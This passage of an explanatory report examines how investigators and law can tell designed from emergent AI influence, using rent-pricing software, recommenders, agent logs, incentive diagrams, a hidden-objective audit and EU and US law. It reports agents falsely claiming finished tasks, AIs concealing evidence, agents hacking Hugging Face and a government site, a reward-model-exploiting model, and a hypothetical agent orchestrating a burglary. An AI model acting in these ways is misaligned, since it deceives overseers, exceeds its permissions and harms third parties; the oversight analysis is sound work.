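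The conditions differed more clearly in other ways. Riedl also measured how well the guesses of three agents together predicted the group's next error. This was about zero with the rules alone and with personas, but clearly positive when agents with personas were also told to think about one another. Lasting differences between agents were more common with personas than without, and most common with the added instruction. Some agents justified their guesses by the experiences of their invented characters, such as rounding up cattle. Without personas or the added instruction, a group's guesses were connected over time, but its agents did not settle into stable roles.

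Stable roles did not make the groups win noticeably more often, and success rates did not differ significantly between the conditions. Groups did better when their agents both worked toward the same goal and contributed something different, but neither helped by itself. Three other capable models gave similar results, while a small one mostly failed to stop swinging back and forth. These results come from a single game designed to reward complementary guesses, and Riedl says much more work is needed to show when such coordination arises in other tasks.

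Riedl assigned the three conditions to otherwise identical groups, so the words added to the prompts caused the difference in structure. No prompt told any agent which number to guess or which role to take, so the division of labour arose among the agents. But Riedl wrote the instruction that produced it, to see whether it would do so. The result therefore doesn't fit well at either end of the five grades, which run from intended effects to those that arise only from interaction.

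In the left-and-right example, two agents that cannot see each other could match and mismatch on cue if someone had given them both a prepared list of moves. Each agent's moves could look random while S still equalled one bit. The test would correctly show that the pair was more than the sum of its parts, even though a person had planned every move.

The same would apply to the landlords whose pricing programs keep rents high. An economist might take the town's average rent as V and find that it predicts next month's average better than the separate rents do. That would be evidence that the programs were acting together, but it would not show whether they had learned to do so from one another or the vendor had written a line in their shared configuration telling them to consider what the others might charge.

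## What records and controlled experiments can show

The economist studying the landlords' rents could answer part of her question by reading the configuration their programs share. If it includes a line telling each program to consider what the others might charge, somebody probably wrote that line, and older versions of the file may show when. If not, she could check what the programs read about one another's rents before raising their own. Outsiders can rarely do either. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Alan Chan, Carson Ezell and colleagues, proposes that agents carry identifiers and that logs record their activity. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Chan and others, discusses shared systems for tying an agent's actions to a person or organisation.

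### Configurations and their history

An agent's configuration can show whether anyone told it to do what it did, so the attribution conjecture holds only while configurations stay private.

Investigators need the old versions of an AI system's instructions as well as the current one. The edit that made Grok talk about South Africa lasted only hours, so anyone who read the instructions a day later would have found nothing wrong. With a dated history, investigators can compare each edit with the changes in behaviour that followed.

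The history should also record who made each change, because some agents can edit their own instructions. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make agents fail. The agents ran on OpenClaw, the framework behind most of Moltbook's agents. OpenClaw keeps an agent's persona, operating instructions and notes about its user in text files, which it feeds to the model on every turn, and the agent can rewrite any of them. An inspector who finds "recommend this currency" in such a file therefore can't assume that a person wrote it. The agent may have copied it from another agent, and Shapira and colleagues saw unsafe practices spread between agents.

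A configuration can also fail to show that people directed the agent, because they can give it orders in conversation. People started most of the agents' actions in this study. Many actions that looked autonomous involved someone restarting a failed job or telling an agent to check its email. Some behaviour comes from the model's training rather than the files or the conversation. For example, Grok 4 looked up Musk's posts although its instructions apparently did not mention him.

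Publishing configurations can do harm. A personal agent's files include details about its owner, and a bank that published its rules for spotting fraud would help the fraudsters. For pricing software, publication could even lead to what the economist fears, because landlords who could read one another's pricing rules would find it easier to keep rents high together. Operators could instead show the files only to an auditor, or publish a hash of each version, which is a short string calculated from the text that changes if even one letter does. A landlord could then keep the text secret until a court asked for it, and the court could use the hash to check that he had handed over the original. The hash would not prove that his program had used that file.

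### Logs

A log of what agents read and sent can show whether they got an idea from one another. Without one, it is hard to tell, as a further analysis by Zerhoudi and colleagues shows. They tracked mentions of 47 capabilities, such as automated trading, across communities on Moltbook. Agents might have mentioned the same capability because they were repeating one another's posts or because their owners had given them similar instructions. To test this, the researchers shuffled the dates of the mentions 1,000 times, keeping each agent in the communities where it had posted, and checked whether the real dates were more clustered than the shuffled ones.

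The clustering was unlikely to be chance for harmless tools such as GitHub and for capabilities with both good and bad uses, but chance could explain it for risky ones such as software exploits. Clustering doesn't prove that agents learned from one another, though, since a product launch could prompt thousands of them to mention the same tool on the same day. Zerhoudi and colleagues accept that they cannot fully separate the two explanations by observation alone. A log of everything each agent had read would help a great deal, because an agent that mentioned a tool before reading any post about it did not learn of it on Moltbook.

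Such a log would include a lot of information about people other than the agent's owner. If an agent handles its owner's email, for example, the log would contain messages from people who never agreed to have them stored. Companies would also worry about secrets in the log, and whoever held the logs for a whole platform would know more about its users than they would like.

Logs can mislead by what they omit. When OpenClaw's heartbeat wakes an agent and nothing needs attention, the agent returns a fixed phrase, which the software suppresses. A log of sent messages would therefore leave out the times the agent checked and did nothing, which are useful for judging how often it acts unprompted. The problem is more serious with the pricing programs, which can keep prices high without exchanging messages. An investigator would find no conspiracy in their messages and would need a record of the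 prices they read.

An agent's account of its own actions is also unreliable. Shapira and colleagues found several cases in which agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise. Investigators should therefore prefer records made by the computer to the agent's own account. Those records need protecting too, since an agent with enough access could alter them. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, summarises a post of 6 October 2026 on its *Updates* page. The post argues that AIs are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, so developers should treat their monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure.

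### Identifiers

An identifier ties an agent to its operator, which helps show whether many agents belong to one person. A register of verified operators might have quickly shown whether one person controlled the four accounts that wrote a third of Moltbook's early comments, unless the operator had used false names. An identifier could also have shown that the agents questioning Amap belonged to Tencent, even though they said they were Claude.

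But knowing who owns an agent does not show whether the owner told it to act. Zerhoudi and colleagues had owner data for every agent profile they collected and still could not tell which posts people had directed. If a company's agent posts an insulting review of a rival, the rival can use the agent's identifier to trace it to the company and complain, but not to learn whether the company ordered the review, wrote a careless instruction, or ran an agent that had picked up insulting language from other reviewers.

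People can also lie about who they are. Shapira and colleagues distinguish the identity an account displays from verified authority, and found that agents were vulnerable to people who impersonated their owners. If an impostor gives the order, the agent's identifier will be genuine but point to the wrong person. A stolen identifier would be worse, because it would make an innocent operator look guilty.

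Users would lose anonymity. A tenant who sends an agent to collect evidence against her landlord may have good reason not to sign her name. A registrar could hold the names and reveal them only under a court order, though users would have to trust the registrar. A narrower measure before the US Congress would apply to federal agencies, which have less claim to anonymity than private citizens. The AI INSIGHT Act would require them to identify the agents on their own networks and control what those agents can reach, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*.

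### Re-running the system

Records show what happened and in what order. To find out what caused it, an investigator has to change something and see whether the result changes. Researchers have done this in simulations. Bichler and colleagues hid rivals' prices from agents, and Riedl added an instruction to agents' prompts. If the rent-setting vendor gave the economist its software, she could vary the connection and the instruction in one experiment.

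She would set up a simulated town and run the programs under four conditions, either alone or connected, and with or without the line about what other landlords might charge. A program running alone would still need other rents to work with, so she would feed it a recording of the town's rents from before the increase. It would receive its rivals' prices, but they could not react to it. For each condition she would count the share of runs in which rents ended up at least 10% above the competitive level. Here are three invented sets of results.

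| Alone, without the line | Alone, with the line | Connected, without the line | Connected, with the line | What causes the high rents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 30% | 31% | The network |
| 1% | 30% | 1% | 30% | The instruction |
| 1% | 2% | 3% | 40% | Both together |

When the rates are 1, 2, 30 and 31%, connecting the programs adds 29 percentage points with or without the line, and the line adds one point whether or not the programs are connected. When the rates are 1, 30, 1 and 30%, the line adds 29 points and the connection adds nothing, so a landlord whose program had the line but no contact with the others would still charge too much.

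The programs produced high rents in 1% of runs with neither the line nor the connection, 2% with the line alone, 3% with the connection alone, and 40% with both. If the two effects simply added up, the rate with both would be 1 + 1 + 2 = 4%, so the other 36 points come from the combination. Removing either the line or the connection would remove nearly all the harm, so blaming one of them alone would be arbitrary, as it was with the changes that together made GPT-4o flatter people. An economist who tested only the line, on one program by itself, would have found a one-point effect and cleared the vendor.

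Telling these patterns apart would not take an enormous number of runs. With 200 runs for each condition, a measured rate of 30% would be accurate to within about six percentage points. Smaller differences need more runs, and reliably telling a rate of 1% from 3% would take roughly 770 for each condition.

The experiment also tests only the line she suspects. Every other line in the configuration is present in all four conditions. Suppose the vendor had also written "never be the cheapest in the street", which has little effect until programs that follow it interact. Her results might then be 1, 2, 30 and 31%. She would correctly conclude that the high rents depended on the network, but she could not conclude that nobody had planned them, since the vendor might have known what would happen when the programs interacted. The experiment can identify a cause, but she would have to read the vendor's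 emails to learn what it wanted.

### What a re-run cannot recover

Even a perfect copy of the software would not recreate the town, because the original tenants had particular jobs, children and savings, and some have since moved away. The economist could use the old records in place of simulated tenants, but they show only how people responded to the rents they were actually offered. If a re-run program set the rent at £900 for a flat that was really let for £1,000, she would have to estimate how many people would have applied. If she overestimated how readily tenants move, competition in her simulated town would be tougher than in the real one.

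The programs may also have changed. A fresh copy of a learning program may act quite differently from one that has learned from the same street for three years. Agents accumulate memories, and developers withdraw old models. A model may also respond differently if it can detect that it is being tested.

Rare effects are especially easy to miss. If an effect doesn't appear in 300 runs, the economist can be 95% confident only that it occurs in fewer than about 1% of runs. If it occurs once in 2,000 runs, she would have about a 14% chance of seeing it in 300, yet if 5,000 towns used the software, she should expect two or three of them to suffer from it. If she does reproduce the high rents, she has shown only that the software could have caused them, because something else, such as a new railway station, might have raised rents in the real town.

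### Drawing the incentives

An investigator can sometimes tell from a system's design, without running it, whether it has an incentive to influence people. In the method Tom Everitt, Ryan Carey and colleagues set out in *Agent Incentives* (2021), the investigator draws a diagram of the system's decision, its objective and the things that connect them, with an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly affects. A system has what they call an instrumental control incentive when influencing something is a means to its objective. For a system that makes a single decision, this is possible only if a path of arrows runs from the decision, through that thing, to the objective.

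One of their examples is a recommender that chooses posts and earns a reward for clicks. The diagram has these arrows:

- posts shown → clicks
- posts shown → users' later opinions
- users' original opinions → users' later opinions
- users' later opinions → clicks

The posts affect users' later opinions, which in turn affect what they click. Changing what people think can therefore be a way of getting more clicks, even if no engineer wanted that.

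In an invented example of how this could work, a recommender must choose a two-day plan for a user who starts out fairly calm. Balanced posts would get six clicks a day. Angry posts would get only five clicks on the first day, but they would make the user angrier, and she would click nine times on the second. The angry plan gets 14 clicks and the balanced plan 12, so a system that maximises total clicks chooses the angry plan.

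Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system instead for the clicks that a model of the user's *original* opinions would predict. By that measure the angry plan earns five clicks each day, or ten in total, and the balanced plan scores higher with 12. The posts may still change what the user thinks, but the system no longer gains from this because her later opinions don't affect its reward. A user who was already angry would still get angry posts, since the system is still rewarded for showing people what they originally liked.

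The same kind of diagram works for pricing programs, with a separate diagram for each program. A seller's price affects its rival's next price, which affects the seller's later profit, so influencing the rival is a means to profit. When Calvano and colleagues took away the programs' memory, they in effect removed the arrow between one seller's price and the other's next price, and most of the extra profit disappeared. The diagram can thus show a reason for collusion that nobody wrote into the programs.

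This method has an important advantage over the experiments, because a developer can use it before launch. A developer who has drawn the path through users' opinions and released the system anyway can't easily claim later that the effect was a surprise. But an incentive doesn't prove that the system will act on it, since a weak system may never discover that anger brings more clicks. The diagram also depends on the knowledge of whoever draws it. An engineer who forgets that posts change opinions will conclude that the system has no incentive to change them. She may also leave out part of the process that selects the system. If the recommender is rewarded only for the same day's clicks, making users angry gains it nothing extra on the first day. But if the company then filters versions by their clicks over a month, the path through users' opinions returns.

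The diagram also starts from the objective the developers wrote down. Training does not guarantee that the finished model pursues it, so an auditor may have to look for an objective that no diagram shows.

### An audit for a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere tested whether auditors could find a model's hidden objective. They trained a model to pursue an objective that it would not readily admit to, then gave it to four teams who did not know what the objective was.

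The researchers trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They first added documents to its training data describing errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors. It also exploited others that it had only read about, which suggested that it had learned the general aim of pleasing reward models, not just specific tricks.

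Three of the teams could examine the model's internal workings and search its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model questions and read its answers, and did not find it. The successful teams' methods included testing the model's behaviour, analysing its training data, and interpretability, which means studying the calculations inside a model to see what it represents.

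The result suggests that access matters a lot. But only one team lacked it, so the teams' skill or luck could also explain the difference. The exercise was also easier than a real investigation because the teams knew there was something to find, and because the objective came from documents in the training data. If a model acquired an objective through millions of small rewards, no document would describe it. The exercise is therefore better evidence that an auditor restricted to conversation can miss an objective than that an auditor with full access would find it.

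### Investigating the root cause

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI said that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, METR called on AI companies to track such incidents systematically and have the worst ones investigated in depth, ideally by outsiders (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). In a report published that May, METR had documented 44 cases in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

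Investigators would first establish which models took part, what safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in slightly different conditions. They would then look for the cause, asking whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether it had appeared suddenly. They would also check whether the developer's planned remedy would deal with that cause.

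METR says investigating an incident would require running the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff, and using software to search the training data for similar incidents. More thorough work would include ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data to see how the resulting model behaves. This is like removing the suspicious line from the rent-setting software, though retraining a model takes far longer than editing a file. METR expects a full investigation to last weeks or months, and suggests shorter initial ones to give the public the basic facts.

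The investigation of the Hugging Face incident was much more limited. Ryan Greenblatt, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk published it in August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), they worked on OpenAI's premises for six days, analysed about 1,300 transcripts and agreed in advance to answer seven questions. They took no payment. OpenAI had the right to redact the report, and the investigators say the company cut nothing important to their conclusions. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI limited their investigation to the week of the attack, although the agents had been breaking into systems for two months. OpenAI had also deactivated and encrypted the model responsible for most of the activity,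 so the investigators could not question or re-run it.

Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacking, to read the log because reading it all by hand in the time available would have been "completely infeasible". Wijk told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and that the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it. The investigators did not notice the model lying, but said they were not confident they would have caught it. A large log may therefore answer fewer questions than hoped if the only reader fast enough to get through it tends to believe the agents under investigation. One partial safeguard would be to use several unrelated models and have people check the passages where the models disagree.

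### Who controls the records

Outsiders gained more access in October 2026, when Anthropic gave six METR researchers work laptops and access close to that of its own employees, as UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports. Anthropic cannot block what they publish. It can ask them to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture, and METR may say publicly what kind of information it removed and whether it agreed with the removal.

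OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, on varying terms. The blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the conditions for Apollo Research, which will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI will also choose which of its staff Apollo may speak to. That matters for judging whether an AI's behavior was designed or emerged, because the engineer who wrote an instruction often knows best what it was for.

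Even under a generous agreement, outside reviewers work mostly from what the company has recorded. METR says its review of a 2025 risk report from Anthropic drew on internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. Such reviewers can spot weak reasoning or a contradiction between two documents, but they will have trouble finding something that the company's own monitoring missed. That worry is realistic, since METR reported in October that one of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents after spending three weeks trying to defeat it. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do.

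Some people want investigators to have legal powers so that they don't have to rely on companies' permission. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, say that no American agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts of the Hugging Face incident. They propose a body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and can demand evidence, and whose work is helped by a rule that aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records. A bill from Senator Edward Markey would create a board with the power to subpoena evidence about major cyber incidents, including those involving AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. A subpoena would have helped investigators get past the limits that OpenAI set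 on dates and questions, but it could not produce transcripts that a company had never kept. A duty to preserve evidence, including working copies of the models involved, may therefore be at least as useful to anyone trying to re-run what happened.

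## How law treats intended and unintended influence

How much evidence a regulator needs depends on the legal rule. Take the app whose makers kept whichever version earned the most, and so kept one that made lonely users anxious about closing it. Under a rule about purpose, the regulator would need to show that the makers wanted anxious users, which means finding out where the effect came from, probably from internal messages. Under a rule about effects, it would need to show only that the app harms people in this way. Under a rule about foreseeability, it would need to show that a careful maker would have foreseen the harm and could have prevented it, whatever these makers knew. Many laws combine these rules, sometimes in a single sentence.

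### A ban on purpose or effect

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting" how people behave. The technique must seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to one they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The ban protects even people who know that a system is using such a technique on them but cannot resist it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. It has applied since 2 February 2025, and regulators can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

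The words "purposefully" and "effect" are hard to reconcile, because a technique that nobody meant to use does not seem purposeful. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* address this by including techniques that "objectively aim" to undermine people's free choice, as well as those designed to do so. On this reading, the ban covers a system that manipulates people even if no human intended it to. A model might learn manipulation from training data that contains a lot of it, or because human raters score manipulative answers higher. A regulator would not have to find out who intended the result, but it would need evidence of a plausible causal link between the technique and what people did.

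Foreseeability still matters under the guidelines, which exempt incidental manipulation if the company took appropriate precautions against any significant harm that was reasonably likely. In one example, a chatbot meant to help people live healthily pushes some users to exercise without rest or water until they suffer something like a heart attack. The design is benign, but the ban would still apply because the provider could reasonably have expected some users to follow the advice and took no suitable precautions. It would not apply if a user became depressed because of events in his own life that the provider could not have known about.

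These guidelines are not binding (Radel-Cormann 2025, *Prohibited AI practices*), so a court could decide that "purposefully" requires a person with a purpose. A company arguing for this could quote the guidelines themselves, which recommend interpreting the bans narrowly because violations carry the Act's highest fines.

Under the effect wording, a regulator examining the flattering update to GPT-4o would not have to choose between OpenAI's two accounts of its cause. It would still have to show that the flattery distorted people's decisions and was likely to do them significant harm. It would probably also ask why none of the tests required before release measured flattery, and give OpenAI some credit for withdrawing the update within days.

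The ban covers much less of what networks do, because it concerns techniques that an AI system uses on people. Ten identical hiring programs that reject the same applicant do not manipulate her. Pricing programs that keep rents high do not manipulate tenants either, since tenants can see what the rent is. Even where one system's manipulation depends on other systems, its provider could argue that it did not control what those systems did and could not have foreseen it.

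### Risks from a platform's design

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) takes a broader approach to the largest online platforms and search engines, with at least 45 million users a month in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess systemic risks, including risks to users' mental well-being, that stem from the "design or functioning" of the service and its algorithms, or "from the use made of their services". An instruction to promote a topic would fall under design, a tendency that a recommender learned by itself under functioning, and a campaign run through outsiders' agents under use. A regulator can therefore act on a risk without deciding which of the five grades it belongs to.

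PPC Land's *Systemic risk* describes how the duty works. Platforms must repeat the assessment every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks. They must keep the supporting documents for three years and hand them over on request. Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find, which can include changing the design of the service or its recommender. Because the assessment is mandatory, a platform cannot defend itself by saying that it never looked for a risk.

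The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* found that the platforms' first risk assessments largely failed to consider how platform design contributes to risk, and were vague about the data and methods behind their conclusions.

The Commission has since brought cases about design itself. In February 2026 it provisionally found that TikTok's endless supply of new videos could push people into "autopilot mode". Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the Act makes platforms "responsible for the effects they can have on their users" (quoted in Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). TikTok called the findings categorically false. In July the Commission reached a similar provisional conclusion about Facebook and Instagram.

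On 6 November the European Commission made its first provisional finding against a recommender system. Advertising.gr's *Προειδοποίηση της Κομισιόν προς το TikTok για τις επιπτώσεις του αλγορίθμου του* explains that the more a user watches one kind of video, the more of it TikTok's "For You" feed recommends. The Commission gives the example of someone who repeatedly watches weight-loss videos. The system counts this as interest and shows more of them, which may worsen an eating disorder. Pressing the "not interested" button may not change the feed much, because the algorithm gives more weight to how long people watch than to what they say they want. The Commission thinks TikTok should stop using viewing time to choose videos, rely more on stated preferences and test the algorithm regularly.

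The law also requires TikTok to offer a non-personalised feed, but an official told reporters that only 0.2% of its users choose it, according to Mitk.am's *ԵՄ-ն մեղադրում է TikTok-ին «ճագարի անցքեր» ստեղծող ալգորիթմ մշակելու մեջ* (2026). By the tests for control, TikTok's users can override the recommender, but almost none do. They might like the personalised feed, not know about the alternative, or find the alternative dull.

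These findings do not depend on TikTok having wanted anxious or unhappy users. TikTok disputes them, and a spokesperson quoted in Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* said that the Commission had made fundamentally inaccurate statements about how the platform works. TikTok can now inspect the evidence and reply in writing. It risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, but Mitk.am reports that the Commission has accused TikTok of breaching EU rules five times without yet fining it.

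American states based their case against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, on the accusation that it deliberately designed its platforms to make teenagers addicted. In 2026, 48 of them reached an agreement with the company. Eunews (2026) reports that 52 members of the European Parliament then complained that American courts had protected children faster than the European Commission had. A Commission spokesperson replied that the American case had lasted three years, while the Commission had reached the same preliminary conclusions in two.

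This comparison is a little unfair to the Americans, because they have an agreement and the Commission has only a provisional finding. It is also hard to tell how much time the Commission saved by not having to prove purpose, since its investigation of Meta examined internal documents too.

### Prices without an agreement

Competition law depends much more on how the influence arose. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Landlords generally break no law by watching one another's advertised rents and separately deciding not to undercut them, even if tenants pay as much as a cartel would charge. A prosecutor has to show that the high rents came from an agreement.

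The most important American case about pricing software concerned RealPage, the country's largest supplier of rent-setting programs for apartment buildings. Its software recommended rents using private data from competing landlords, such as signed leases and expected vacancies. The US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains why the government considered this an agreement. Each landlord signed its own contract with RealPage, and the government argued that by signing, each agreed to share sensitive data and to use a program that aligned its prices with its competitors'. It also alleged that RealPage and the landlords knew the software was designed to do this. In the government's account, the effect was therefore intended, although the landlords never needed to meet and fix a price.

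No court ruled on that theory in the government's case against RealPage, because the two sides settled in November 2025. A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*).

The settlement restricts what the software can learn from and do:

- When it recommends a rent, it may generally use only the landlord's own data and public data.
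- Private data used to train its models must be at least 12 months old and must not come from leases still in force.
- Landlords must be free to reject any recommendation, and each must set its own conditions for accepting recommendations automatically.
- Any limit on how far rents can move must be the same for increases and decreases.
- A monitor will check compliance for three years, which the government can extend by up to 18 months.

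The rule about equal limits matters because unequal limits can raise rents without anyone planning it. In an invented example, a program lets the rent rise by up to 5% a week but fall by at most 1%, and demand alternates between strong and weak weeks. Each pair of weeks multiplies the rent by 1.05 × 0.99, or about 1.04, so after ten pairs the rent is 47% higher although demand has not grown overall. With a limit of 5% both ways, it would be about 2% lower.

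When a building has too little history of its own, RealPage's software borrows data from elsewhere. RealPage is also no longer allowed to use the same borrowed data for buildings in the same area that have different owners. This restriction addresses a less obvious source of similar prices, which is many copies of one model working from the same data.

The settlement does little about programs that learn on their own to keep prices high. The programs in the experiments by Calvano and colleagues used only the prices each seller had charged, and landlords often advertise theirs. RealPage's software may still use such public data, and the settlement does not bind RealPage's competitors. The terms do prohibit the conduct the government had complained about, so a critic quoted in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters': Trump DOJ Settles Price-Fixing Case With RealPage* was too harsh in saying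 that the settlement "gives a green light to algorithmic price-fixing across the economy". But the terms also show companies how much they may still do.

California amended its competition statute in 2025 through Assembly Bill 325, which took effect in January 2026. The law covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. It bans using or distributing one as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and it also bans coercing somebody into adopting the price the algorithm recommends. The law makes it easier to start a case, because a plaintiff has to describe a plausible agreement but need not at that stage offer facts that tend to rule out independent decisions. This can help establish whether the influence was intended, since plaintiffs usually get access to the defendants' emails and software only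 after a judge has let the case go ahead.

The three approaches treat the same high rents differently depending on how they came about.

| How rents became high | Sherman Act, section 1 | RealPage settlement | California's 2025 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlords agree to charge whatever one program recommends | Illegal | RealPage must leave each landlord free to refuse | Illegal |
| Landlords sign up separately to software that uses their private data | Illegal according to the government, but its case against RealPage ended without a ruling | RealPage must stop, with narrow exceptions | Illegal if part of an agreement, or if someone coerces users to adopt the price |
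| Separate programs learn from public rents not to undercut one another | Generally legal | Not covered | Not covered |

Tenants have also sued. In October 2026 a federal judge in Tennessee gave final approval to settlements in which landlords will pay about $360 million (Monterose, 2026, *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*). According to Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell*, 41 companies are paying and deny breaking the law. RealPage is not part of these settlements, and the tenants' case against it continues. The settlements also leave open how far competition law reaches software of this kind. A legal expert quoted by Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, called the result "not the final word necessarily".

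### Careless makers and defective products

Someone whom an AI system has injured usually wants compensation, and the maker's purpose matters less for that. In most legal systems she can sue for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea in 1947 as an inequality. A person is negligent if he leaves out a precaution when

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the app will cause £50 million of harm by making lonely users anxious, and that fixing it would cost £5 million. The expected loss is £10 million, so leaving out the fix is negligent. But P has to be the probability that a careful maker would have estimated beforehand. If the best estimate at the time was one in twenty, the expected loss was only £2.5 million,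 and the makers were not negligent even though the harm happened.

American families and school districts have used this kind of argument against social media companies, in cases that began to reach juries in 2026. They argue that the companies should have known that features such as endless scrolling would harm children, and failed to prevent the harm or warn of it. A plaintiff does not need to prove that a company wanted addicted children, though an employee's message saying so would help. Because negligence depends on what people knew or should have known, these cases still involve a long search through company files.

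European law also allows some claims without proof of carelessness. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers software, including AI systems, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules. The maker is liable if a product is less safe than people are entitled to expect and that defect causes the damage. In judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider its ability to keep learning after release. A maker therefore cannot avoid liability simply by showing that it did not program the dangerous behavior its software learned.

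The directive also makes it easier to get evidence. A court can order a company to disclose what it knows, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Foreseeability still matters somewhat, because a maker can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless national law has removed that defence.

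Under the directive, only people can claim compensation, not companies, and only for certain kinds of damage, mainly death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and loss of property or data. A man who has a heart attack after following a chatbot's advice could claim, but a tenant whose rent is too high or a job applicant who never gets an interview could not. Many of the ways AI might control people would therefore cause no damage that the directive covers.

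The European Commission notes that the AI Act leaves compensation to this directive and to national law. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive to help people prove fault in claims about AI, but later withdrew it.

### When an agent breaks the law

Purpose matters most in criminal law, which generally requires a guilty mind. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes how an AI agent could bring about a crime in which no one has a guilty mind. Agents can already hire people for small jobs through websites, including RentAHuman, which exists for that purpose. An agent could pay one person to photograph the back door of a warehouse, another to hire a van and a third to collect some boxes, without any of them knowing about the burglary. If the agent's user asked only for cheap stock, the user did not intend the burglary either. The agent has no legal personality, so no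 court can convict it.

Something close to this has happened, with a chatbot instead of an agent. On Christmas Day 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had told his companion on the chatbot app Replika that he was an assassin, and it had replied that it was impressed. The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for his crime. Krook points out that in English law a few encouraging words can be enough to make someone an accessory, but a chatbot cannot have the intention that the offence requires. The judge did not focus on whether the company behind the app was liable. Chail had a clear purpose and was sentenced to nine years, to begin in a secure hospital, so the only gap in responsibility was for the chatbot's encouragement.

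Krook proposes to fill such gaps with different rules for different people. Users and the people whom agents hire would be strictly liable (liable without proof of fault) for risks that are common knowledge. Anyone who knowingly bypassed an AI system's safeguards would commit an offence that depends on intent. Developers would be liable for systemic risks and harm to the public. This is a reasonable way to divide responsibility, but strict criminal liability would be severe for someone who took a photograph for £10. Much would depend on what courts took to be common knowledge.

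Companies that run AI agents can now less easily claim that they could not have foreseen an agent's unauthorised actions. Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'* describes an OpenAI agent that, in June 2026, broke into an Australian government website when it met obstacles while researching public spending on health care. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, agents took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs. Joanna Smykowski, a New York lawyer, told Live Science that a company could not avoid responsibility merely by saying that the AI had acted on its own. A lawyer suing over a later incident would certainly cite these incidents to show that the operator could have foreseen it.

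Liability is harder to assign when agents from several operators cause harm together. Suppose a small clinic's booking website crashes when agents from more than six companies use it at once. One morning agents from ten companies arrive, the site fails, and the clinic loses £10,000. Courts usually begin by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. Each company can truthfully reply that the site would have crashed anyway, because agents from the other nine would still have been there, so by this test none of the ten caused the crash.

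Courts already have ways to resolve this puzzle. When two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, judges in many countries do not excuse both fire-raisers. They may treat each fire as a cause because it contributed substantially to the damage. Under joint and several liability, the clinic could then recover the full £10,000 from one company, which would have to collect £1,000 from each of the other nine. This protects the clinic if some of the companies are bankrupt or cannot be found. The EU's new directive applies joint and several liability when more than one company is liable for the same damage.

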